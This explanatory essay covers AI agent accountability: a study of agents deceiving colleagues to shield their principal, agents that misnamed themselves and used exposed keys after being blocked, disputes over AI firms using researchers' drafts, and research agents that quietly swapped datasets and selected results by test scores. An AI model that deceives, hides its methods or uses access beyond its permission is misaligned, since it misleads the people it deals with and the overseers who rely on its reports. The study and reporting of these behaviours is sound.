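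### An agent that serves its principal too well

Agents can also be loyal at other people's expense. In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) simulated a company where four employees let personal agents plan their next round of work. Two data scientists, Alice and Carol, must take different projects, one of which means working with Bob. Both have told colleagues in private messages that they refuse to work with him because of harassment and sexist comments. Their agents can read these messages but have instructions not to reveal private matters. The agent chairing the discussion keeps asking for "the actual obstacle".

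Alice's agent can give the real reason and break a confidence. It can invent a reason, although nobody instructed the agents to deceive. It can refuse to give a reason, in which case the planning stalls unless Carol's agent gives way. Or it can accept the project with Bob and abandon what Alice wants.

The researchers ran the scenario ten times with each of nine models. Their main figures cover the seven open-weight models (models that anyone can download), which gives 140 agents representing Alice or Carol. Of these, 135 tried to avoid Bob, and 107 of those misled the others. Forty-one made false claims, such as that Alice was very well prepared for the other project. In 20 of these 41 cases, the model's reasoning beforehand included an acknowledgement that the claim was false, usually followed by an argument for dismissing the doubt. The other 66 misleading agents made only true statements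 but gave a substitute for the real reason, which the researchers call *misdirection*.

Stricter confidentiality instructions had a large effect on leaks and pushed deception up:

| Instruction on confidentiality | Revealed the wish to avoid Bob | Made a false claim | Misdirected | Did not deceive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 21% | 38% | 38% |
| Medium (the main experiment) | 29% | 29% | 47% | 20% |
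| Strong | 1% | 28% | 41% | 21% |

The second column overlaps with the others because an agent could both leak and mislead. The secrecy achieved little, since only 16 of the 70 runs in the main experiment ended with both projects properly staffed. In a further test with five models, ordering agents never to lie on Alice's behalf reduced neither false claims nor misdirection. Across all nine models, 31 of 180 agents also offered the other data scientist a favour that their own employee had never approved.

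The two closed models made fewer false claims. Four of 20 Claude Opus 5 agents made them, as did two of 20 agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. However, 11 of the 20 Claude agents misdirected, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's rule against misleading by selective framing. GPT-5.6 Sol made no deceptive statement in 11 of 20 cases, but in a variant of the scenario where a colleague's meeting request gave it a ready excuse, it used the excuse in eight of ten runs.

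Taraz and colleagues do not claim that these rates would hold in other settings. They used a single scenario, removed the easy alternatives to lying and chose a secret that many decent people would also lie to protect. Some models seemed to recognise that they were being tested, although this did not seem to make them more honest. The modest result that matters for counterparts is that an agent with an ordinary task and a secret to keep may give outsiders a false reason even when nobody has asked it to.

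Everyone in the simulated company knew which agent represented whom, so a colleague could at least treat what Alice's agent said as an argument on Alice's behalf. The postdoc does not know whom Dana Reeve represents, so when Reeve explains why the raw files are needed, the postdoc cannot allow for the drug company's interests. The problem is more serious when the company behind an agent is itself trying to make the discovery.

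### Agents that said they were Claude

In October 2026, a group of researchers who call themselves the Swarmchasers asked an agent where it came from, and they had enough other evidence to check its answer.

The group had noticed agents trying to get information from Amap, a Chinese map service owned by Alibaba, such as the share of visitors who used each entrance of a zoo. When Amap blocked them, the agents tried other methods, including using access keys left exposed in public code. The group's final count was 2,818 attempts between 28 September and 8 October, most of which failed or returned nothing useful.

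The agents appeared to be reading the group's preliminary report, since one began to use the word "fleet", which the group had coined for them. So the researchers added text to the report that software would read but most people would not see. NDTV's *Chinese AI Agents Told Researchers They Were Claude. They Likely Weren't* reports that this text led to an inbox and asked the agents for their model, task and operator. About ten messages had arrived by the next day. "Model: Claude (Anthropic), running in Claude Code," one agent wrote, referring to Anthropic's coding tool. A New York Times reporter who sent questions through the researchers got a similar reply in Chinese, which Infobae's *Agentes de IA chinos se unieron al grupo de agentes de IA* (2026) gives in translation. The agent said it was a single assistant, Claude, and that a user, whom it didn't identify, had asked it a factual question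 about a tourist site.

The researchers had reasons to doubt the name, and Exame's *Eu sou o Claude* (2026) gives the fullest account of their tests. They asked 12 models to write programs under similar constraints and compared the results with 426 programs from the fleet. Claude models used capital letters in the opening line that marks a web page in 79 to 97 per cent of cases, while none of the fleet's programs did. About two-thirds of the fleet's programs fitted on a single line, against 3 to 10 per cent of Claude's. The researchers say this comparison of styles does not settle which model was at work.

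The researchers also asked various models who they were, without standing instructions that might suggest an answer. Hy3, a model made by the Chinese company Tencent, called itself Claude in 29 of 36 trials, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in nine of 44. Neither did so in Chinese, in 12 trials each. A model can pick up another's name by training on text the other produced. It may also repeat the name from instructions in the surrounding software that identify it as Claude Code. The researchers think the second explanation is more plausible. The Chinese reply to the reporter also slightly supports it, because the two models misnamed themselves only in English, though so few Chinese trials are thin evidence.

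The researchers could more easily establish who ran the agents, using evidence that didn't depend on the agents' answers. The agents' programs sent results to online inboxes that recorded where each inbox had been created. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent fleet likely from Chinese firm Tencent pulled data* reports that 15 of the 16 inboxes the researchers could read came from Tencent's cloud service. That alone shows only where the agents ran, since anyone can rent a cloud server. Nine requests also carried the name of an intermediary server, "hysandbox-ats", which looked like a reference to Tencent's Hunyuan models. Whoever runs such a server picks its name, so the researchers treated this as another self-description. One request provided stronger evidence because it reached an inbox a second after the inbox was created and 35 seconds before the address appeared anywhere in public, so it must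 have come from the same system that created the inbox.

Two days after the final report, Tencent said that the agents belonged to its evaluation of third-party models and that the activity did not come from Hunyuan, according to The Indian Express' *China’s Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour*. The intermediary server's name had therefore indicated the right company but the wrong model. Tencent has not publicly identified the model, so some of the agents could conceivably have been telling the truth.

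An agent can only report what its training and instructions have given it, and either can be wrong without anyone intending to deceive. Shevlin's correspondent and Tenner both called themselves Claude, and both could be wrong for this reason. Yue's coming forward gives some support to the correspondent's claim, but nothing similar supports Tenner's.

### What a credential could prove

The Swarmchasers had thousands of public records to work with, but a postdoc who has only one email can learn where it came from only if someone attaches evidence to it before it reaches her.

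Digital signatures are the usual proposal. The sender holds a secret key and publishes a matching public one. Software uses the secret key to compute a code from the message, and anyone with the public key can check that the code was made with the secret key and that nobody has altered the message since. How useful a signature is depends on who vouches for the owner of the key. The second agent that wrote to Schneier invited him to verify it at its own website, which could show that the same party ran both the site and the mailbox, but not who that party was.

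*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes a fuller scheme, built on the systems that already let people log in to one website with an account from another. It uses three linked tokens. The first identifies the user, and the second identifies the agent. In the third, the user authorises that agent to act and sets limits on what it may do. A website or a correspondent could then check all three tokens and the links between them.

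| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own statement | What the agent answers when asked | Whether the answer is true |
| Signature tied to a web domain | Whoever controls the domain sent the message | Who that is |
| Statement signed by the model's developer | Which model wrote the text, and that a known account requested it | What the account holder told the agent to do |
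| Authorisation signed by an identified operator | A named party approved this agent for a stated task | Whether the operator works for someone else, and whether the agent kept to the task |

The running example gets difficult in the last row. The consultancy could honestly sign everything in its own name and the postdoc would still not know about the drug company, because a signature can't reveal a client whom the signer leaves out. The form would have to include the question "On whose behalf?" and the consultancy would have to answer it. The protection would then come from the consequences of giving a false answer under a verified signature.

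A developer's signature would also have quickly exposed a false "Claude", if Anthropic signed Claude's output and people expected to see the signature. Open-weight models cannot be checked this way, because anyone can run a copy on their own machine, where no company can vouch for what it writes.

Credentials could also help agents recognise their owners, since Shapira and colleagues found that agents were vulnerable to people who faked an identity. But the non-owner who got 124 email records from Ash did not need to pose as its owner. Even a perfect identity check would not have prevented this without a rule, enforced outside the model, about what non-owners may receive.

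Honest operators also need a reason to identify their agents. The agent Tenner complained to Schneier that websites blocked it just as they block undeclared bots, even though it declared itself an AI in everything it posted. If this is right (the only evidence is the agent's own log), declaring an agent currently brings no benefit. If websites admitted agents with a traceable operator, honest operators would have a reason to use credentials. Once most of them did, a missing credential would become grounds for suspicion. Operators with good reasons for privacy, such as whistleblowers, could lodge their names with a third party that reveals them only on a legal order. With that arrangement in place, Shambaugh could have sought the operator's name through such an order.

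### Who answers when the operator cannot be found

Agency law has long dealt with people who act for someone they do not name. In the United States, the standard summary of this law is the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), which courts often follow. When a human agent makes a contract and the other side knows who the principal is, the contract normally binds the principal and not the agent. If the agent says that there is a principal but doesn't name it, or hides the principal's existence, the contract normally binds the agent as well. The other side therefore has someone to sue, and the agent has a reason to name the principal.

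The rule does not work when the agent is software. The *Restatement* treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, so a program cannot legally be an agent, and it has no money to pay damages. The relevant party is the nearest person or company behind it. Dana Reeve is the consultancy's instrument, and the consultancy is the drug company's agent. If the postdoc has a contract to exchange her files for an analysis and the analysis never comes, she can probably enforce the contract against the consultancy, even if she never learns who the client was.

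Under the doctrine of *apparent authority*, someone who seemed to have a principal's permission can bind the principal, but only if the principal's own words or actions created that appearance. If Dana Reeve claims to write for a famous university, that claim alone does not bind the university. So an agent's claim about whom it acts for is weak evidence in law too.

Operators sometimes argue that the software acted by itself. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the suggestion that the airline's chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and ordered the airline to pay a passenger to whom the chatbot had given wrong information about fares. MJ Rathbun's operator, who denied having ordered or read the attack, is in a somewhat better position than the airline, because defamation often depends on what a person knew or intended. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue in *The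 Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024) that the law should instead judge those who deploy AI by whether they took reasonable care. The operator would then have to defend the personality file and the decision to let the agent publish unread.

All of this assumes that somebody can find the operator. A court can order an email provider, a code-hosting site or the model's developer to hand over an account holder's details. Getting such an order takes money and a lawyer, and it may fail if the company is abroad or the account details are false. If the agent uses an open-weight model on a home computer, the model's developer may have no account details to hand over.

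That leaves the developer, the one party whose name is often known. A claim that the agent was acting for the developer would probably fail, because agency requires the principal's consent and control, and Anthropic neither knew of Yue's letter to Shevlin nor asked for it. A claim that the model was a defective product is more promising for some kinds of harm. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. But it compensates only for injury, damage to property and the loss of data that the victim did not use professionally, so it would not cover harm to Shambaugh's reputation or to the postdoc's sequences.

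## When the company behind the agent wants the same discovery

Suppose the postdoc turns down Dana Reeve's offer and analyses her own raw files with a commercial AI assistant instead. The postdoc knows the assistant is an AI, it follows her instructions, and nobody has lied to her. But the company that trained it may also run a biology laboratory, and her unpublished sequences are now on that company's servers.

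Two disputes in September 2026 arose from this kind of arrangement. In one, two mathematicians had used OpenAI's tools on a problem close to one OpenAI later announced it had solved. In the other, a biologist had described a group of enzymes to Anthropic's Claude before Anthropic announced that Claude had found them. Nobody has shown that either company used the researchers' material.

### The proof about fluids

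The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians have long asked whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can *blow up*, or reach unlimited speed within a finite time. This is one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, and a proof of any one of four statements would settle it. Under statements A and B, the motion always stays smooth when no outside force acts on the fluid. Under statements C and D, it can blow up when a smooth outside force does act on the fluid (the *forced* case). The Euler equations are the same equations without viscosity, and mathematicians often test ideas on them first.

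Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, worked together on forced problems as a private project. They extended a programme that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed over several years. They used Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and Buckmaster says they put all their drafts into Codex.

The company's side of the sequence below comes from OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), and the pair's side from Buckmaster.

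| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 August | Buckmaster and Alpöge obtain a blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force. They finish checking it by computer a week later. |
| 28 August | OpenAI starts training a new internal model. |
| 1 September | OpenAI hears rumours that someone has solved two Millennium problems, and sets agents running on the new model to work on all the open ones. |
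| 3 September | Buckmaster writes to a mathematician at OpenAI about the rumours. |
| 5 September | OpenAI's agents reach a proof of statements C and D for Navier–Stokes after about 88 hours. |
| 6 September | OpenAI finishes checking the proof by computer. Its researchers speak to Buckmaster twice. |
| 8 September | Buckmaster and Alpöge release their results. OpenAI announces its own later that day. |
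| 9 September | OpenAI issues a stronger denial about the use of Buckmaster's data. |

Buckmaster says OpenAI's researchers first told him that the model had only received the problem statement. He says it emerged during the calls that a whole team had worked on the effort, tried several approaches and given the model easier problems first. OpenAI's post describes much the same process. Separate groups of agents received different versions of the problem. Nearly 100 agents first solved the unforced Euler problem in about 50 hours. Staff then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution, and used Codex to carry useful ideas between groups. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents.

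Both sides also agree that OpenAI started after hearing something about the pair's work. OpenAI says it took the rumour to mean that they had solved Navier–Stokes, and learned only on 6 September that they had solved forced Euler. Buckmaster suspects that the company knew more. "When I heard 'forced,'" he wrote, as quoted in Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'*, "it was a bright red flag", because he knew of almost nobody else pursuing that route.

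The word "forced" is weak evidence, since versions C and D are part of the official problem and anyone who tried every version would have tried them. The method is better evidence. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the two approaches "appear to be different". However, Scientific American reports from a briefing that Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics research, said the agents had solved Euler by different means from the pair but had used a similar method for Navier–Stokes.

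Buckmaster and Bubeck also disagree about credit. Buckmaster says that Bubeck wanted Alpöge removed from the authorship of a paper because Alpöge works at Anthropic. Bubeck denies this but has apologised for one remark, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*. The Next Web also reports that no independent process has tested either account. Resolving this dispute would reveal little about whether the drafts reached OpenAI's model.

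### Two denials, a day apart

OpenAI said in its post that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen any of the pair's work before the pair published it, and that nobody had accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It said that "de-identified data derived from their usage of our products" was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but conceded that it could not rule this out.

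*De-identified data* is information stripped of names and other personal identifiers. The Indian Express' *Navier-Stokes problem* notes that it isn't publicly clear how OpenAI de-identifies data. Removing the name from a medical record deals with much of the worry, because the patient mostly wants nobody to know the record is hers. But a mathematician wants credit for an argument, and the argument stays in the data after his name is removed. De-identification may even leave him worse off, since nobody can trace the idea back to him.

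Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* reproduces a stronger statement that OpenAI gave the New York Times the following evening. In it, the company called it "impossible" that anything Buckmaster had typed into Codex in the previous two months had affected the system, through training or otherwise.

This denial covers the period from early July to 9 September, which includes the breakthrough of 15 August but not the earlier part of the year, when by Buckmaster's account the pair were slowly improving preliminary results. It also names only Buckmaster, although he had spoken of "our sessions". The two statements are consistent if the data that OpenAI couldn't rule out was older or came from another user's account. One possible reason for the cut-off is that recent conversations had not yet entered any training set.

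### The enzymes

The second dispute involves reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, which reprints a New York Times report, gives both sides.

In 2022 Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist, found unusual reverse transcriptases in jumbo phages, a type of virus that infects bacteria. He consulted briefly for the company ReNegade Therapeutics, which filed a patent in 2023 that covered these enzymes among others and listed him as a co-inventor. He then moved to the University of Copenhagen to study them further. His group called them "jumbotrons" and had not published on them by September 2026.

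For about three years the group also used Claude to write code, draft manuscripts and do administrative work. Mestre gave it drafts of his dissertation and of a paper on the jumbotrons. He says the group had noticed arrays of RNA genes beside the enzymes more than a year before the dispute. They had supported the observation with data from a 2022 experiment that recorded the viral RNA in an infected microbe, and had also told Claude about that. The New York Times reviewed messages, figures and other records that seem to show Claude was extensively involved in his research.

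On 23 September, Anthropic announced that its agents had discovered a new enzyme system. Its scientists had given the agents five examples of reverse transcriptases and access to databases of billions of gene sequences. The agents wrote their own search software and found candidate enzymes in jumbo phages, each close to an array of RNA genes. They also retrieved the data from the same 2022 experiment. Anthropic named the enzymes array-associated reverse transcriptases, or ARTs, and said the AI had taken "the first steps of a biological discovery on its own".

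On 27 September, Mestre said these were his jumbotrons. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work on the system, that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts", and that its molecular biology team had no access to them.

Mestre does not claim to know that Anthropic used his work. He doubts that agents could have found such rare enzymes so quickly, since their RNA genes are hard to distinguish from random sequence, and he found the overlap with his analysis striking. But he says that "coincidences happen" and that people in his field do similar things. The shared experiment would be less surprising if few laboratories have published RNA data from microbes infected with jumbo phages, which a specialist could check.

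Anthropic's reply was about published work and did not answer Mestre's question. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, said that he and others had known about these systems for years through conversations with Mestre. So specialists knew of the enzymes before the agents found them, but that doesn't show how the agents found them.

### How an idea could get from a chat to a discovery

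An idea in a researcher's chat could reach the company's own project because staff read the conversation, because the project's agents retrieved it, or because the company trained a model on it. The agents could also arrive at the same idea without any of this. The companies' replies cover these possibilities unevenly:

| Route | OpenAI on the proof | Anthropic on the enzymes |
|---|---|---|
| Staff read the conversations | Its researchers did not see the pair's work | Its molecular biology team has no access to transcripts |
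| Agents retrieved the conversations | Its agents did not see the pair's work | Not addressed separately in its statement of 27 September |
| The company trained on them | Impossible for Buckmaster's last two months of Codex prompts, unlikely for other data | Claude was not trained on any user transcripts |
| The agents found the idea independently | The proofs differ significantly | The AI took the first steps on its own |

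These replies all come from companies with an interest in the answer, and those companies also hold most of the evidence.

The simplest possibility to investigate is that somebody read the conversations. Companies can record which employees open a customer's data. An entry showing that a member of the project had opened Buckmaster's sessions in August would nearly settle the matter. Finding no such entry would be reassuring only if the record was complete and an outsider could confirm that nobody had altered it. The search should also cover employees outside the research team. Someone who reviews conversations for misuse might see a draft and mention it to a colleague, and Anthropic's assurance about its biologists would still be true.

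A hint that reached the project in this way would probably have entered through a prompt, so the prompts are worth reading too. OpenAI says it offered to show the pair all the prompts it used. Bubeck told Wired that OpenAI had not used the pair's prompts or proofs to prompt its models. Anthropic's report did not include the exact prompts. Publishing them, along with the five example enzymes, would show whether its staff had pointed Claude towards jumbo phages.

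A record of every command the agents ran is the useful evidence of what they retrieved. OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet and run code, under what the company describes as monitoring and isolation. The Next Web reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, has denied that people or AI systems searched user data. A command that fetched one of Buckmaster's sessions would disprove his denial. To confirm it, OpenAI would have to show that the agents' computers had no connection to the place where it stores conversations, and that none of the commands reached it by some other path. The system's design isn't enough evidence by itself, because agents can do things nobody planned, as the UK AI Security Institute's agents did when they used GitHub accounts that an earlier agent had left for them.

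### Training is harder to trace

A company can truthfully answer a question about access without answering the question about training. Andreas Thom, a mathematician who works on groups, says this happened to him before the Navier–Stokes announcement. He and a colleague in Dresden had spent months discussing a problem with ChatGPT when OpenAI announced a closely related result. According to Notebookcheck, he asked two OpenAI researchers whether the conversations had entered the training data, and whether the system could access them while it worked on the proof. One of them, Mark Sellke, replied, "that did not happen".

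Thom argues that this reply addressed only direct access. After reading OpenAI's later admission about de-identified data, he called it unjustifiably broad and, in hindsight, dishonest. That is a harsh reading of a one-line reply that Sellke may have meant to answer both questions. Still, Buckmaster describes a similar exchange. When he asked whether the model had trained on the pair's Codex sessions or had access to them, he was told that it did not look up user data. He asked again about training and says he got no answer.

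A company investigating whether a model had trained on the drafts would first check the account settings, which show whether the conversations were eligible for training. It would then search the training data for distinctive passages from the drafts. A match would confirm that a model had trained on them. Finding no match would rule out exact copies, but the process that removed the names might also have reworded or summarised the text.

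Even a match would not show that the drafts affected the proof. The cleanest test would be to train a second model on everything except the drafts and see whether it could still find the proof, but this would be extremely expensive for a model of this size. OpenAI could instead give the task to an older model whose training data predates the pair's work. If that model found the proof, the drafts weren't necessary, but a failure would show little because older models are usually also weaker.

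Outsiders can do much less. They can give a model the beginning of an unpublished argument and see whether the model continues it in the author's notation, but OpenAI has not released the model that found this proof. A researcher could prepare for a future dispute by using an invented term throughout her drafts. If a later model used the term in the same sense, she would have good evidence that it was trained on them, provided that she had never published the term or shared it elsewhere. If the model didn't use the term, she would have little evidence either way.

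### Finding the same thing independently

The agents' records are the best evidence of whether they rediscovered the decisive idea independently, because the records would show when it first appeared and what the agents had read and tried by then. An idea that developed over thousands of messages, after several failures, would look like the agents' own work, while one that appeared complete at the start would suggest that the model had learned it in training, though possibly from a published paper.

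Quanta Magazine reports that both teams relied on the work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, so one would expect some similarity between the proofs even if neither team had seen the other's. Differences between the proofs don't rule out that one team learned from the other's drafts, because a single remark that an approach seems to work could save a competitor months and would leave no trace in the finished proof.

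OpenAI's strongest evidence is its Euler result. The pair proved a blowup with an outside force, while the agents found one without any, where the blowup has to come from the fluid's own motion. Copying the pair's proof would not have produced that result, but their drafts may have helped in a less direct way.

For the enzymes, Anthropic or an independent laboratory could run an inexpensive test by giving the same prompts and five examples to another company's model, ideally one that Mestre's group had never used. If that model also found the enzymes in jumbo phages, Claude could have found them without having learned about them from Mestre. The testers would have to allow for public clues, because patent applications normally become public about 18 months after filing, and the one from 2023 may have made some of the sequences available to any model.

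The correctness of a result doesn't show where it came from. OpenAI checked its proof with Lean, a language that lets software verify each step of a mathematical argument, but the check would give the same result whether the agents had invented the key idea or taken it from someone's draft. An anonymous Belgian researcher observes in *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026) that the byline on OpenAI's paper names only "OpenAI", so readers can't tell what staff, agents and earlier mathematicians each contributed.

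A rumour is the only thing known for certain to have reached OpenAI. Altman has said that the company heard that Anthropic's models had solved a major problem, and "were curious if ours could do it too". Such news is useful to a competitor because it suggests that an answer exists and is within reach, and it is most useful to one that can immediately put thousands of agents on the problem. According to Live Science, OpenAI told reporters that a similar effort would have cost a customer $15 million. The rumour, the published papers and that amount of computing are enough to explain the Navier–Stokes proof without the drafts, though they don't rule out that the drafts contributed. If this explanation is right, no privacy setting would have protected Buckmaster and Alpöge.

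### What the settings allowed and what researchers expected

Whether OpenAI was allowed to train on the drafts depends on the type of account. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, reports that OpenAI says it does not train on enterprise customers' inputs by default, while people with personal ChatGPT accounts can opt out. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem*, reports that OpenAI may likewise train on Codex content from a personal account unless the user opts out.

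It is unclear which kind of account Buckmaster had. He says he pays for his group's tools out of his research funds, which he could do with either kind. OpenAI was entitled to train on his drafts if he used a personal account and left the setting alone, but doing so would have broken its promise if he had a business account with the usual terms.

Anthropic's denial is surprisingly broad given its terms. In August 2025 the company announced that it would train on new or resumed conversations from consumer accounts if users allowed it. The notice it showed them had the setting already switched on. The new terms excluded business customers. If those terms still applied in 2026, the statement that Claude "was not trained on any user transcripts" can be true only if Anthropic had not used this permission for the models in question, or if the spokesperson meant something narrower. Anthropic could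 clear this up by saying which models the statement covers. Much of what Mestre uploaded before the change would have fallen outside the new terms unless he later resumed those conversations.

Vijay Keswani, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology, Delhi, told The Indian Express that a company's terms might allow it to use a researcher's de-identified conversations, but that this differs from the researcher knowingly consenting to their use "in a competing research effort". Many users would take "improve our models" to mean that the next version will write better code or make fewer mistakes, and would be less likely to think that it might compete with them for their next result.

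That expectation was more reasonable when many of them signed up. Mestre began using Claude about three years before Anthropic announced its findings from a new biology laboratory. When a company starts doing its own research, a user's permission allows it to do something new with their drafts, even if the wording hasn't changed.

Buckmaster and Alpöge could not have learned from a general opt-out setting whether OpenAI would take up their own problem, even though they could be expected to know more about training than most scientists. Both used AI models heavily, and one worked for an AI company. A company could cite this experience and the available opt-out in its defence, but the setting does not let a user allow her conversations to improve the product while refusing their use in the company's own research.

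If two people write a paper together and one of them pastes the draft into a personal account with training switched on, the other's business account does not protect it. Mestre and several colleagues all shared material with Claude, and OpenAI's stronger denial covers only one of two co-authors. A research group that wants to keep its drafts out of training has to check every member's account.

OpenAI and Anthropic could reduce the misunderstanding by adding a sentence beside the setting: "We may use models trained on your conversations in our own scientific research." Some researchers would still leave the setting on, and their consent would be better informed than if they had read only "improve our models".

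### How mathematicians responded

Mathematicians had begun to organise before the dispute. In June 2026 a working group released the Leiden Declaration, which makes recommendations on AI to mathematicians, institutions and policymakers. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it.

On 11 September, three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 Fields Medal winners published a joint letter. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* reports that they called the goals of AI companies and mathematicians "severely misaligned". They wrote that solving problems is a means to understanding, which requires time and collaboration. Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians* quotes their complaint that companies often rush to announce solutions before there is time to write them up properly or cite earlier work, which raises "severe attribution and plagiarism questions". The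 signatories asked mathematicians and AI companies to address these issues urgently.

Buckmaster's own papers illustrate the complaint about haste. He apologised for their quality, called the Euler write-up "AI slop", and said outside pressure had kept the pair from spending the weeks it needed.

Better data terms would solve only part of this problem. Even if OpenAI agreed never to train on scientists' drafts, it could still hear a rumour and set 10,000 agents to work on it. Terence Tao, one of the signatories, made this point on Mastodon, Live Science reports. He warned that mathematicians may now have an incentive to stop sharing promising research directions, which would reverse centuries of open science.

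An individual can respond more quickly than a profession, but has few good options. Mestre told the New York Times that he was ending his projects with Claude and moving to other models. He will have to ask their makers what they do with his drafts and whether they are also looking for new enzymes.

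## What agents can do, and have done, without their users knowing

Mestre can ask a company what it does with his drafts. A scientist who has an agent run her experiments also needs to know what the agent did, and the company that made it may be unable to tell her. She knows that the agent is an AI and which company made it, but she often sees only the finished paper, which the agent also wrote.

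### Experiments on the wrong data

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) compared the papers written by two research agents with what the agents had done. The agents were Agent Laboratory, from the chip company AMD and Johns Hopkins University, and The AI Scientist v2, from the Japanese company Sakana AI. Each takes a machine learning task, plans experiments, writes and runs the code, and drafts a paper.

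The researchers invented a puzzle because the models inside the agents might have seen the answer to a published research problem in training. The agent receives strings of coloured shapes, each labelled "accept" or "reject" according to a hidden rule. The rule might require exactly three triangles and a red fourth symbol. The agent has to build a program that learns the rule from some of the strings and then classifies others it has not seen.

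The researchers then reversed the labels on 20 or 30 per cent of the test strings without telling the agents. Even a program that has learned the rule perfectly is marked wrong on every reversed string, so it scores about 70 per cent when 30 per cent are reversed. A much higher score suggests that the program had access to the test labels or that the agent tested it on other data.

Each agent did 20 runs. The AI Scientist v2 reported accuracies between 97 and 100 per cent in four of its runs. Luo and colleagues found no sign that it had looked at the test labels, but its code showed that it had used only part of the supplied data or generated its own dataset. It did one or the other in five runs altogether. Agent Laboratory used part of the data in one run and an invented dataset in another, which it described in its log as a way to speed up training or prototyping. Neither run's paper mentioned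 the change, and some of The AI Scientist v2's papers also left it out.

When Shah presented the results at a research-integrity conference in May 2026, some coverage went further than the preprint. NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*, which relays a report in Science, says the agents fabricated results when experiments did not go as expected. The preprint supports the narrower claim that the agents got their results from real experiments, but ran them on data other than what a reader of the paper would assume. Either practice misleads the reader, but looking for missing experiments would not reveal the second, because the experiments were run.

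Checking results against the 70 per cent ceiling didn't catch every case, and in ordinary research nobody knows the ceiling. Agent Laboratory's run on invented data reported 66 per cent, which would have looked normal to anyone who had not read the code.

### Choosing the best result

Both agents produce several candidate experiments and use a built-in scoring step to choose which one to develop or report. Luo and colleagues wanted to know whether this step favoured candidates that happened to do well on the test data.

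Machine-learning researchers normally compare methods on one set of data, the validation set, and keep a separate test set for a single final measurement. If they choose a method by its test score instead, they select partly for luck. Suppose five methods are equally good and their test scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of two points. The highest of the five scores will on average be about 2.3 points above the methods' true performance.

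The researchers took a set of 20 projects, each with five candidates that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. They then made a copy of the set with the test scores reversed, so the candidate with the best training and validation results had the worst test score. A scoring step that ignored the test data would choose the same way on both sets. Each agent made 200 choices on each set. In the table, "best" and "worst" refer to the training and validation results.

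| Agent | Test scores | Chose the best candidate | Chose the worst candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | Original | 78.5% | 1% |
| Agent Laboratory | Reversed | 43.5% | 10% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Original | 82% | 0% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Reversed | 31.5% | 49% |

The test scores clearly influenced both agents, though they influenced The AI Scientist v2 more. The figures don't show how many of the agents' papers contain an inflated result, because the researchers created the conflict between the scores by hand. Library Learning Space (2026), in an extract from the Science report, calls the behaviour "p-hacking", the usual name for running an experiment many times and reporting only the best outcome.

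The AI Scientist v2 also tended to choose easy tests. When it had to pick four of 20 datasets and could see the best previous score on each, 47 per cent of its choices came from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18 per cent when it saw no scores. Agent Laboratory mostly took the first four on the list. Luo and colleagues found that the agents made arbitrary choices of accuracy measure, but found no evidence that either picked whichever measure made its results look better.

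### What the logs showed

To test whether a careful reader could have found these problems, the researchers had an AI model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, audit projects for four flaws: choosing unsuitable datasets, letting test data into training, misusing accuracy measures, and selecting results by test score. They gave it 200 projects for each flaw, and half of each set had the flaw.

The auditor was right 51 per cent of the time, about chance, when it had only the paper, and 74 per cent of the time when it also had the logs and code. Accuracy improved most for test data that had leaked into training, from 45.5 to 80 per cent. For selection by test score, it rose from 53.5 to 70 per cent.

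This was easier than a real audit because the auditor knew which flaw to look for and the researchers had inserted some of the flaws themselves. Substituted datasets were not among the four flaws tested. Even with the logs, the auditor wrongly flagged 30 per cent of sound projects. If only one project in ten had a flaw, fewer than a quarter of the flagged projects would have it. A flag is therefore enough reason to check the code, but not to accuse anyone.

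Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require the full logs and code of AI-generated research, but most developers do not make this possible. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 systems in *Autonomous Research Agents* and found that 83 per cent release their code, but only 38 per cent release the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run.

Logs also take a long time to read. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that going through the logs of agents that had written two papers took more than a hundred hours. It found, among other things, that the agents had ignored explicit rules about how long to spend exploring and how often to seek a review.

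The developers of the two systems did not dispute the findings. NDTV reports that Samuel Schmidgall, who helped develop Agent Laboratory, called them "worth taking seriously" and said such systems already come with disclaimers that people must oversee every stage. Jeff Clune, who helped create the first AI Scientist, said he and his colleagues were "not advocating that people simply use these systems" and publish the output as it is. Sakana AI did not respond to Undark's request for comment for *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026).

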